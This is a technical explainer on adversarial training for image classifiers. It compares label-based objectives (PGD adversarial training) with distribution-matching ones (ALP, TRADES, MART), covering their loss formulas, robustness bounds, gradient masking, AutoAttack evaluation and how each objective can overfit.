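# Distribution-matching and label-based objectives in adversarial training: how TRADES and logit pairing differ from PGD adversarial training, and where they overfit

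## Adversarial training and the two kinds of objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Images are the best-studied case. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image. Adversarial training is the standard defence for image classifiers. The developer attacks the network throughout training and updates its weights on the resulting altered images, rather than only on ordinary ("clean") ones.

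A label-based objective compares the network's output on an altered image with the true label, so an altered image of a cat should still be classified as "cat". PGD adversarial training (PGD-AT) is the usual example. A distribution-matching objective compares that output with the network's own output on the clean image, and the loss falls when the two agree, whether or not they are correct. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) and TRADES both contain a term of this kind. With matching, a network may learn to give agreeing outputs on the particular alterations it meets in training while other alterations of the same size still fool it, which would make it look more robust than it is.

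### The threat model

A claim of robustness needs a stated limit on what the attacker may change. This limit is the threat model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as the set of valid inputs within a distance ε of the original. Most work on these objectives uses the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the allowed set around a clean image $x$ is

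$$B_\epsilon(x)=\{x' : \max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon,\ \ x'_i\in[0,1]\}.$$

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every value in the picture independently by up to 8. Some papers round the budget to 0.031.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, so it can compute gradients. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, acknowledge that they chose the L-infinity limit because it suits benchmarks, and that realistic attackers would probably do something harder to describe.

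### Logits, probabilities and losses

For each image the network computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1(x),\dots,z_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

Label-based training uses the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class $y$:

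$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y)=-\log p_y(x).$$

It is zero when the network puts all its probability on the right class, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. To compare two outputs with each other, TRADES uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x'))=\sum_k p_k(x)\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')}.$$

This formula does not use the label. The divergence is zero exactly when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Its value depends on the order of the arguments. For example, if the clean probabilities for two classes are 0.9 and 0.1 and the adversarial probabilities are both 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 with the clean output first and about 0.51 with the adversarial output first.

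Matching logits is stricter than matching probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The logits (2, 0) and (12, 10) give identical probabilities, so their KL divergence is zero, but the squared distance between the logits is 200.

### The min-max problem and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast adversarial training as a problem with one optimisation nested inside another:

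$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\mathrm{CE}(p(x'),y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed image with the highest loss for fixed weights θ. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts θ to make this worst loss small. If the worst loss over the whole set were small, no allowed change could fool the network. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation.

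That approximation is usually projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an L-infinity budget it goes as follows.

1. Start from a random point in $B_\epsilon(x)$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign at each value shows whether raising that value would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip the result: bring any value that has moved more than ε back to the limit, and any value outside the range 0 to 1 back into it.
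5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In one line, with Π for the clipping,

$$x'\leftarrow\Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\big(x'+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'}\mathrm{CE}(p(x'),y))\big).$$

PGD-10 means PGD with ten steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a perturbation budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step instead. The choice depends mostly on training time. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) point out in *Fast is better than free* that an attack of N steps makes training roughly N times slower than ordinary training. Developers therefore train against short attacks, and careful ones test against longer and more varied attacks.

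Once the attack has finished, the developer treats $x'$ as a constant and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, justifies this step. If $x'$ maximises the loss and the loss is smooth enough, the gradient at $x'$ also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues concede that neither condition quite holds, since common network components have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The theorem also assumes that the attack maximises the same quantity that training reduces, which is not the case for several of the methods below.

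### Five objectives

Below, $x$ is the clean example, $x'$ the adversarial example and $y$ the true label. Each loss is for one image, and training averages it over many.

PGD-AT uses the cross-entropy twice. The attack maximises $\mathrm{CE}(p(x'),y)$, and the outer loss is that same quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PGD-AT}}=\mathrm{CE}(p(x'),y).$$

The clean image plays no part in it except as the centre of the box. Kannan and colleagues put it back in, to protect accuracy on clean images. They call the mixture M-PGD, for mixed-minibatch PGD:

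$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{M-PGD}}=\mathrm{CE}(p(x'),y)+\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y).$$

ALP takes M-PGD and adds a penalty on the distance between the two sets of logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ALP}}=\mathrm{CE}(p(x'),y)+\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y)+\lambda\,\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert_2^2.$$

Kannan and colleagues reasoned that labels carry too little information. A label indicates that $x$ and $x'$ belong to the same class, but not that $x'$ is closer to $x$ than to some other picture from that class. The pairing term adds this information. The attack is still label-based. On ImageNet, a large dataset with many near-identical classes such as similar dog breeds, they trained with targeted attacks, which push the image towards a chosen wrong class instead of just away from the right one. ALP later failed under stronger attack, but the idea of pairing outputs remained in use.

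TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived from an upper bound on robust error, removes the label from the adversarial side altogether:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}}=\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x')).$$

The TRADES attack maximises the KL term by searching for the allowed image whose output differs most from the clean output. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much agreement between the two outputs matters relative to clean accuracy; in their main experiments it is 1 or 6. The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero at the clean image $x$, so the gradient there is also zero and an attack that started exactly at $x$ would never move. TRADES therefore starts from $x$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, whereas PGD-AT commonly starts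 from a random point anywhere in the box.

Zhang and colleagues state the matching term as a general loss between two outputs and give cross-entropy as an example, while later papers write it as KL divergence. Cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus the entropy of the first distribution, which here is the clean output. The attack cannot change the clean output, so both versions define the same attack. They would differ in the outer loss, because changing the weights changes the clean output's entropy.

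MART, short for misclassification-aware adversarial training, combines a label-based loss with matching. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, use the ordinary label-based attack and then minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MART}}=\mathrm{BCE}(p(x'),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x'))\,(1-p_y(x)),$$

where the boosted cross-entropy

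$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(x'),y)=-\log p_y(x')-\log\big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\big)$$

adds a penalty on the strongest wrong class. The last factor in the MART loss, $1-p_y(x)$, is large when the network does badly on the clean image, so matching counts most there.

The argument behind that factor also shows where the two kinds of objective differ. If the network classifies the clean image correctly, "same predicted class as the clean image" and "true label" place the same demand on $x'$. The demands conflict when it classifies the clean image wrongly, and a matching term then pulls the adversarial output towards the wrong answer until the clean term has corrected the clean prediction. The attacks also differ in this case, because a KL attack maximises the divergence from the wrong output and may therefore produce an image that the network classifies correctly. Wang and colleagues still keep the matching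 term for these images, to stabilise the output where the label alone may be too hard to learn.

| Method | The attack maximises | The outer loss minimises | Where the true label enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | Cross-entropy on $x'$ | Cross-entropy on $x'$ | Attack; loss on $x'$ |
| M-PGD | Cross-entropy on $x'$ | Cross-entropy on $x'$ and on $x$ | Attack; loss on $x'$; loss on $x$ |
| ALP | Cross-entropy on $x'$ (on ImageNet, the attack instead lowers the cross-entropy to a chosen wrong class) | M-PGD loss plus squared distance between logits | Attack, if untargeted; both cross-entropy terms |
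| TRADES | KL(clean ‖ adversarial) | Cross-entropy on $x$ plus β times KL | Loss on $x$ only |
| MART | Cross-entropy on $x'$ | Boosted cross-entropy on $x'$ plus weighted KL | Attack; loss on $x'$; weight on the KL term |

### The attack and the outer loss are separate choices

ALP uses labels to generate its attack and then trains the model to match logits on clean and adversarial inputs, whereas TRADES attacks by maximizing the difference between the outputs on those inputs and then trains the model to reduce it. The attack loss and the training loss can be chosen separately. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) describes combining the TRADES training loss with a cross-entropy attack, and the PGD-AT training loss with a KL attack. The general algorithm in the survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang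 and colleagues, 2024) also has separate loss functions for the attack and the training step.

A standard TRADES run differs from a standard PGD-AT run in its attack, outer loss, starting point and use of clean images. If the two trained networks behave differently, the matching term is only one of several possible causes. Attributing overfitting in TRADES to that term requires an experiment that changes one ingredient at a time.

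Papers differ in how they write and name these losses. Every KL term above puts the clean output first, as Wang and colleagues do. Gowal and colleagues put the adversarial output first, and Zhang and colleagues note that one can exchange the two. "Logit pairing" strictly means matching logits, as ALP does, but people often use the name for TRADES, which matches probabilities. The table of losses in the MART paper gives ALP a squared distance between probabilities instead of logits and omits ALP's clean cross-entropy term. It also shows "clean logit pairing" as a match between clean and adversarial outputs, although Kannan and colleagues used that name for pairing two randomly chosen clean images.

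### Three things called overfitting

Robust overfitting is a failure to generalise from training images to unseen ones. Past a certain point, more training keeps improving robust accuracy on the training set but lowers it on the test set, with the same attack used throughout. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this pattern in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained with a one-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to PGD, while its accuracy against the one-step attack stays high or even jumps. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes this as overfitting to the weaker attack rather than to the training data. Rice and colleagues distinguish it from robust overfitting by running PGD on a batch of training images, which reveals catastrophic overfitting immediately but does not reveal robust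 overfitting.

Critics of matching are concerned about attack-specific overfitting, in which the network withstands its training attack and similar attacks, but not other attacks within the same ε. Catastrophic overfitting is an abrupt case, but the definition requires neither a sudden collapse nor a one-step attack, so a network trained with PGD-10 could develop attack-specific overfitting gradually over many epochs. The usual remedy for robust overfitting is to keep the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. If the developer measures that accuracy with the training attack, this remedy offers little protection against attack-specific overfitting and may even favor weights that have it.

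### Gradient masking and the meaning of robust accuracy

PGD can only follow the gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines gradient masking as occurring when the local gradient does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. PGD then moves in the wrong direction or not at all, even though the adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) distinguishes defences whose design inevitably masks gradients, for instance through a non-differentiable step, from networks that learn to mask them in training. Only learned masking is at issue with ALP and TRADES, since neither changes the network's architecture.

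Large logits are one simple route to it. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

When the network is nearly certain, $p_y$ is close to one and every other $p_i$ is close to zero, so the whole expression is close to zero. Croce and Hein explain that it can round to exactly zero in finite-precision arithmetic, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a thousand would produce this effect without changing any predictions, so the network's measured robustness would go up even though it was no more robust than before.

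Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a particular attack. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a better attack might find one where another fails, so every measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a mathematical certificate. To check whether an attack is too weak to find adversarial examples, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes modifying the defended network so that it is vulnerable by construction, then seeing whether the attack finds the weakness.

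AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks, is a common benchmark for adversarial robustness. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, starting large and halving it when progress stalls. One maximises the cross-entropy. The other maximises a ratio of differences between logits. Shifting or rescaling all the logits does not change this ratio, so making the logits large does not defeat the attack. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square, uses random search on the network's output scores and needs no gradients.

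An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, had already argued for combining attacks image by image in this way. Suppose two attacks each fool the network on 40% of images, with no overlap. Measured with either attack alone, robust accuracy would be 60%, but combining them shows it is at most 20%.

AutoAttack's gradient-free attack, Square, also helps diagnose masked gradients. A white-box attack has more information than Square, so it should do better. If Square does better instead, masked gradients are a likely reason. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) also lists this as a warning sign. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. An attack designed for a particular defence may still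 do better.

AutoAttack is stronger than PGD-10 and should find more adversarial examples on almost any network, so a drop in robust accuracy from PGD-10 to AutoAttack is not by itself evidence of attack-specific overfitting. Better evidence would be a larger drop for a network trained by matching than for an otherwise similar network trained on labels.

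## Mathematical guarantees: what each objective bounds

Zhang and colleagues derived TRADES from a theorem about robust error, the share of inputs on which an attacker with budget ε can make the network predict the wrong label. They proved the theorem for two classes, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The network outputs one score $f(x)$ whose sign is the prediction, which is right when $f(x)y$ is positive. For a network with two logits, $f$ is their difference.

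### Natural error and boundary error

An image can count towards robust error in two ways. The network may get the clean image wrong, in which case the attacker need not do anything. Or it gets the clean image right, but some allowed change carries the image across the decision boundary, where $f$ changes sign. No image falls into both groups, so the two shares add up:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\underbrace{\Pr[f(X)Y\le 0]}_{\text{natural error}}+\underbrace{\Pr[f(X)Y>0,\ \exists X'\in B_\epsilon(X): f(X')Y\le 0]}_{\text{boundary error}}.$$

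Zhang and colleagues use a toy distribution to show that reducing one of the two parts can increase the other. The input is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates between consecutive intervals of width ε. The Bayes classifier, which predicts the likelier class at every point, makes no natural errors. But every point lies within ε of an interval of the other class, so an attacker can always cause an error, and the robust error is 1. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but no attack can change its prediction, so its robust error is 1/2, the best possible.

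In this toy example, a change of size ε alters the true class, whereas adversarial changes to images are usually assumed to preserve it. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) object that if the changes are imperceptible, humans are already both accurate and robust classifiers. They found on CIFAR-10 that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy less as the training set grows, which suggests that limited data is a cause. The split of robust error holds either way because it is true by definition.

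### The TRADES bound

The error count has no useful gradient, so training minimises a smooth substitute $\phi(f(x)y)$, called a surrogate loss. The theorem requires this loss to be classification-calibrated, meaning that wherever one class is more likely than the other, a score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. Without this property, minimising the loss could lead to predicting the less likely class even with unlimited data.

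The ψ-transform, ψ(θ), is roughly the smallest excess loss a classifier can have if its error is θ above the minimum. Its inverse, $\psi^{-1}$, therefore turns a known excess loss into a limit on excess error. For the hinge loss, $\max(1-\alpha,0)$, this limit equals the excess loss. For the logistic loss, which is two-class cross-entropy, the limit is much looser when the excess loss is small. If the excess loss is 0.01, measured with base-2 logarithms, the excess error may still be about 0.12.

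Write $\mathcal{R}_\phi$ for the expected surrogate loss on clean inputs, and use a star for the lowest achievable value. The theorem states that for a non-negative calibrated loss with $\phi(0)\ge 1$, and any λ > 0,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}\le\psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{X'\in B_\epsilon(X)}\phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big).$$

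The first term on the right limits natural error and uses the label. The second limits boundary error and doesn't, for the following reason:

$$\Pr[X\text{ near the boundary},\ f(X)Y>0]\ \le\ \Pr[X\text{ near the boundary}]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\max_{X'}\phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big).$$

The first step drops the condition that the clean prediction is right, which leaves the probability that some allowed change flips the prediction. A flip can be detected by comparing two outputs. The second step replaces the flip with the surrogate, which is at least 1 when the two scores have opposite signs because their product is then negative.

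Dropping the label overcounts errors, since an image that the network misclassifies near the boundary now appears in both terms. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) shows that the overcount is modest. For every classifier and every distribution in its two-class setting, the sum of the natural excess error and the flip probability is at least the excess robust error and at most twice it. Intuitively, a classifier that predicts the likelier class is right at least half the time, so at least half of the flips are real boundary errors. This result applies only to error counts, and the surrogate in the second step can overshoot by any amount.

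### The label-based bound

PGD-AT has a bound too, and it is simpler. If the network misclassifies an altered image, the true class has at most half of the probability, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Hence, for any number of classes,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}\le\frac{1}{\ln 2}\ \mathbb{E}\max_{X'\in B_\epsilon(X)}\mathrm{CE}(p(X'),Y).$$

An average worst-case loss of 0.1 would limit robust error to about 14%. An average above 0.69 guarantees nothing.

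Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the label-based loss bounds robust error, but they object that in complex problems it "might not be tight" and may not capture the trade-off with accuracy. They don't prove that it is looser than the TRADES bound, and either bound can be the tighter one. With the hinge loss, if every clean image has a score of 3 in favour of the true class and an attacker can lower it only to 0.5, no attack succeeds and robust error is zero. The label-based bound is 0.5, while the TRADES bound with λ = 1 is 0, because the product of the scores is 1.5. If instead half of the images have a score of 1 that no attack can change, and the other half have a score of 10 that an attacker can lower to −0.5, robust error is 0.5. The label-based bound is then 0.75, and the TRADES bound is above 1 for every λ.

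The claim that the TRADES bound is the tightest possible rests on a second theorem, which states that, for suitable losses, some distribution and classifier always make the bound almost exact. The proof constructs a distribution on two points and a classifier that predicts "negative" everywhere. No attack can change that classifier's predictions, so all of its robust error is natural error and the matching term is nearly zero. The theorem therefore shows that no tighter function than $\psi^{-1}$ can hold for every distribution and classifier, but it doesn't show how closely the matching term tracks boundary error in a real network.

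Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on a small network that classified handwritten 1s and 3s, with a perturbation budget of 0.1. The two sides of the bound differed by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, which they describe as very small. But the robust error was only about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice the measured value. They estimated the worst case in the matching term with 20-step PGD, which can only underestimate it.

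The TRADES theorem compares robust error with the best *natural* error. In the striped world that best value is 0, so the right-hand side can never fall below 1/2, even for the classifier with the best possible robust error. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) instead uses the best achievable robust error as the benchmark, and gives bounds for the label-based losses that adversarial training commonly uses. But no convex loss, including logistic loss, leads to the best robust error for every distribution. In the standard counterexample, both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε, so the label is pure noise. A classifier can bring the loss to its minimum with scores near zero that are slightly positive everywhere except at the centre, where the score is slightly negative. An attacker can then move any input to a point where the classifier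 is wrong.

Frank describes such cases as atypical. If the classes lie at least 2ε apart, perfect robustness is possible, and excess robust error is at most the excess label-based loss divided by $\phi(0)$. Raghunathan and colleagues have this case in mind for images. The TRADES bound can also reach zero here, because both of its terms are small when the network's scores are large, stable and correct. With exact attacks and a flexible enough network, both objectives therefore lead to perfect robustness.

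### From the theorem to the algorithm

The TRADES algorithm used in practice differs from the theorem. Zhang and colleagues drop $\psi^{-1}$ "for simplicity of implementation" and rely on λ to compensate. With the logistic loss, an excess clean loss of 0.01 therefore enters the training loss as 0.01, whereas the theorem would turn it into 0.12. The theorem also uses λ to rescale the scores inside φ, while the multi-class algorithm places it outside, as the weight β = 1/λ.

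The TRADES paper proves no theorem for the multi-class version of its objective, which replaces φ with a multi-class calibrated loss such as cross-entropy. It lists this extension as one of two "heuristics", the other being the approximate attack. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, later prove that with many classes the excess clean error is at most the square root of twice the excess cross-entropy, provided the family of networks is rich enough. They also prove bounds for a new set of adversarial losses, which add a smoothness term to losses of the cross-entropy type, and report that training with these losses beats TRADES. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) presents these adversarial bounds as the first guarantees of their kind for adversarial versions of such losses. The adversarial bounds do not apply to the TRADES loss.

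Using KL divergence for the matching term weakens the guarantee further. In the theorem, the matching term is small only when both scores are large and agree in sign. KL divergence is small whenever the outputs are similar, even if they fall on opposite sides of the boundary. Suppose the clean probabilities are 0.501 and 0.499, and the attack swaps them. The prediction flips, but the KL divergence is only about 0.000008. So no fixed β makes the KL term alone an upper bound on boundary error. Cross-entropy between the two outputs would avoid this problem, since for two classes it is at least 0.69 whenever the prediction flips. The clean term in TRADES partly compensates, because a nearly even clean prediction adds about 0.69 to the loss. A total loss close to zero would therefore still imply robustness if the attack were exact.

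Zhang and colleagues name two fundamental differences between TRADES and ALP. ALP uses a label-based attack, while TRADES uses a matching-based one. ALP also penalises the distance between logits "without theoretical guarantees", whereas TRADES uses a calibrated loss that their theorems support.

Unlike TRADES, ALP evaluates its pairing term at a point chosen for another purpose, so the term may be far below its worst case. The guarantees differ less than this suggests. Near the decision boundary, a prediction can flip while the squared distance between logits stays small, and the same is true of KL divergence. ALP also keeps the cross-entropy on the adversarial example and adds a pairing penalty that is never negative, so its total loss inherits the label-based bound as long as the attack maximises that cross-entropy. The targeted attacks that Kannan and colleagues used on ImageNet aren't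 designed to do so.

### When the attack falls short of the maximum

All of these bounds contain a maximum over the whole allowed set, and PGD reports only the highest value it happens to find. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the difference the model's obscurity to the attack:

$$\text{measured loss}=\text{true worst-case loss}-\text{obscurity}.$$

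Training minimizes only the left-hand side, which it can do by making the network robust or by making adversarial examples harder for this particular attack to find. The same equation holds for the matching term in TRADES. If the largest KL divergence in the allowed set is 0.7 and the attack finds 0.05, then with β = 6 the training loss includes a penalty of 0.3 instead of 4.2. Because the attack's value is an underestimate, substituting it into an upper bound can make the bound false.

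Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this happens with labels. They point out that one-step adversarial training can reach a global minimum either by making the network robust or by making the one-step attack fail on it. On an ImageNet network, they compared the one-step attack with a stronger iterative attack, which stood in for the true maximum. The one-step attack's approximation ratio was 19% on a normally trained network and 7% on an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's loss surface had become sharply curved near the data, which made a single gradient a poor guide to the maximum. Flatness wasn't the cause, because that network's gradients were larger on average.

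Training with a multi-step attack gave better results. Uesato and colleagues attacked a PGD-AT network on CIFAR-10 with SPSA, which estimates gradients from score changes instead of computing them, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. They call this "far from conclusive", but it suggests that label-based training with PGD need not produce much obscurity. No theorem here predicts whether matching produces more, so this has to be tested experimentally.

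Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that the input with the highest cross-entropy need not be one that the network gets wrong, so even an attack that maximizes cross-entropy exactly can miss an error. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two outputs. In one, the true class leads with 0.11 and the rest is spread evenly, for a loss of 2.2. In the other, the true class has 0.49 and a wrong class has 0.51, for a loss of 0.71. The attack picks the first, which is a correct prediction, and misses the second. A KL attack can fail in the same way when the clean output is certain and correct, because KL divergence then equals cross-entropy to the label.

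If the true worst-case cross-entropy on an image is below 0.69, no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify it, so Robey and colleagues go too far in concluding that surrogate losses void all guarantees on robustness. But their example does show that the attack used in training may never find the trained network's weak points. They propose that the attack should instead maximise the difference between the highest wrong-class score and the true-class score, which is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input.

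### Applying a bound to a trained network

The theorems concern averages over the whole distribution, while training reduces an average over a finite set of images. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of robust training methods, analyzes this gap and offers a theoretical reason why methods that constrain the output probabilities, such as TRADES and MART, tend to have smaller differences between training and test performance. If so, matching should help against robust overfitting. A small difference does not rule out attack-specific overfitting, because a network can exploit a weakness in PGD equally well on training and test images.

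Both bounds become usable for a particular network if someone can prove an upper limit on the inner maximum. Uesato and colleagues describe how certified methods do this by replacing the attack problem with a relaxed version that a computer can solve exactly and whose maximum is never lower than the true one. A low training loss measured with PGD does not provide such a limit, whether the loss uses labels or matching.

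## Gradient analysis: what each loss tells the attack and the model

The bounds do not show whether matching makes adversarial examples harder for the training attack to find. This section examines the gradients, which determine both how the attack changes the image and how training changes the weights. Below, $p$ is the output on the clean image, $q$ is the output on the adversarial image, and $y$ is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class.

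### The attack at the clean image

PGD follows the gradient of its loss with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, this is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, and the choice of loss affects only the weights:

$$\nabla_{x'}\mathrm{CE}=\sum_k (q_k-y_k)\,\nabla z_k(x'),\qquad \nabla_{x'}\mathrm{KL}=\sum_k (q_k-p_k)\,\nabla z_k(x').$$

Suppose the model outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean image and the first class is the true one. At that image, the cross-entropy weights are (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so the attack lowers the first logit and raises the other two. The KL weights are all zero because $q$ equals $p$ there, so the KL attack needs a noisy start.

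Further from the clean image, the two attacks can be very similar. If the network is confident and right about the clean image, $p$ is almost equal to $y$, so the two sets of weights are almost equal to each other. The attacks differ most at the start and on images where the network is unsure or wrong.

### The second-order expansion

Since KL has no slope at the clean image, its behaviour there depends on its curvature. Write the altered image as $x+\delta$, so that

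$$\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x+\delta))=-\sum_k p_k\,\big[\log p_k(x+\delta)-\log p_k(x)\big].$$

For small δ, the bracket is approximately $g_k^\top\delta+\tfrac12\delta^\top H_k\delta$, where $g_k$ and $H_k$ are the gradient and Hessian of $\log p_k$.

The first-order part vanishes. Each $p_k g_k$ is just the gradient of $p_k$, and these gradients sum to zero because the probabilities add up to one whatever the image. For the second-order part, differentiating the logarithm twice gives $H_k=\nabla^2p_k/p_k-g_kg_k^\top$. Weighted by $p_k$ and summed, the first piece vanishes for the same reason as before. The second piece leaves

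$$\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x+\delta))\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta,\qquad F=\sum_k p_k\,g_kg_k^\top.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction of change in the image. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the same approximation and shows that for a softmax network $F$ is a variance of the logit gradients. So $\delta^\top F\delta$ is the variance of the logit changes that $\delta$ causes, with each class weighted by its clean probability. If $\delta$ changes all the logits equally, this variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same.

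In the example above, changing the logits by (−0.1, 0.1, 0) raises the cross-entropy by 0.053 and the KL divergence by only 0.0033. A change a tenth as large raises the cross-entropy by 0.005 and the KL divergence by about 0.00003.

The quadratic form also has the same value for δ and −δ, so to second order KL can't distinguish a change that lowers the network's confidence in its prediction from one that raises it. The third-order term does distinguish them. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) proves that, for a two-class linear model and a small enough budget, KL is larger in the direction that lowers the predicted class's probability. For example, if the network gives the predicted class a probability of 0.9, lowering its logit by 1 produces a divergence of 0.059, and raising it by 1 produces 0.035.

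### Starting from noise

The TRADES attack starts by adding random noise $\delta_0$, with a standard deviation of 0.001, to move off the flat point. The gradient at the noisy input is approximately $F\delta_0$. This is tiny, but PGD uses only its sign, so in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 setup the first step still moves every pixel value by 0.007. Five such steps are enough to reach the budget of 0.031.

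The first step also changes the logits far more than the noise does, because its effects add up across the image while those of the random changes mostly cancel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If they all influence the logits equally, a sign step of 0.007 in the right direction changes the logits almost 400 times as much as typical noise does. A step proportional to the gradient would barely change the image.

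However, sign steps can't correct a bad direction. In a two-class linear model, the KL gradient points towards greater confidence if the starting noise raised the predicted class's score, and towards less confidence if the noise lowered it. Every later step continues in the same direction, so half of all starts make the model more confident in its original prediction, and the attack fails if that prediction was correct. More steps wouldn't help, although a new start might. A cross-entropy attack on this model always lowers the true class's score.

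Real networks are nonlinear and have more classes, so a KL attack that starts badly may recover, though how often it fails to is an empirical question. When the network is confident, $q$ and $p$ can also round to the same numbers after so little noise. The gradient is then zero, and so is its sign, so the attack takes no step. Cross-entropy loses its gradient through rounding only when the network is confidently right, but KL can also lose it when the network is confidently wrong.

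### Virtual adversarial training

The zero-gradient problem was already known when TRADES appeared. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method for smoothing a network's outputs around each image, including unlabeled ones. The method used the network's own output as a "virtual" label and looked for the small change to the image that moved the output furthest in KL divergence.

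They used the quadratic approximation directly. If δ may have at most a given Euclidean length, $\delta^\top F\delta$ is largest when δ lies along the principal eigenvector of $F$, the direction of greatest curvature. Computing the whole matrix would be too expensive, so virtual adversarial training finds this direction by power iteration:

1. Draw a random direction $d$ of length one.
2. Move the image a very small distance ξ along $d$ and compute the KL gradient there, which is approximately $\xi Fd$.
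3. Rescale the gradient to length one and use it as the new $d$.
4. Repeat if desired, then scale $d$ to the full budget.

In the journal version, *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) set ξ to one millionth and find that one iteration is enough for good results. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the trained network had a test error of 0.64%, compared with 0.84% with smoothing in random directions and 1.11% without smoothing. These are errors on clean images, so they show that the direction matters for generalisation but not that the network resists a strong attack.

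The first step of TRADES is close to one round of this power iteration, except that it takes the sign of the gradient instead of rescaling it. TRADES then computes new gradients farther from the clean image, where the quadratic approximation may no longer hold, while virtual adversarial training relies on gradients computed right next to the clean image.

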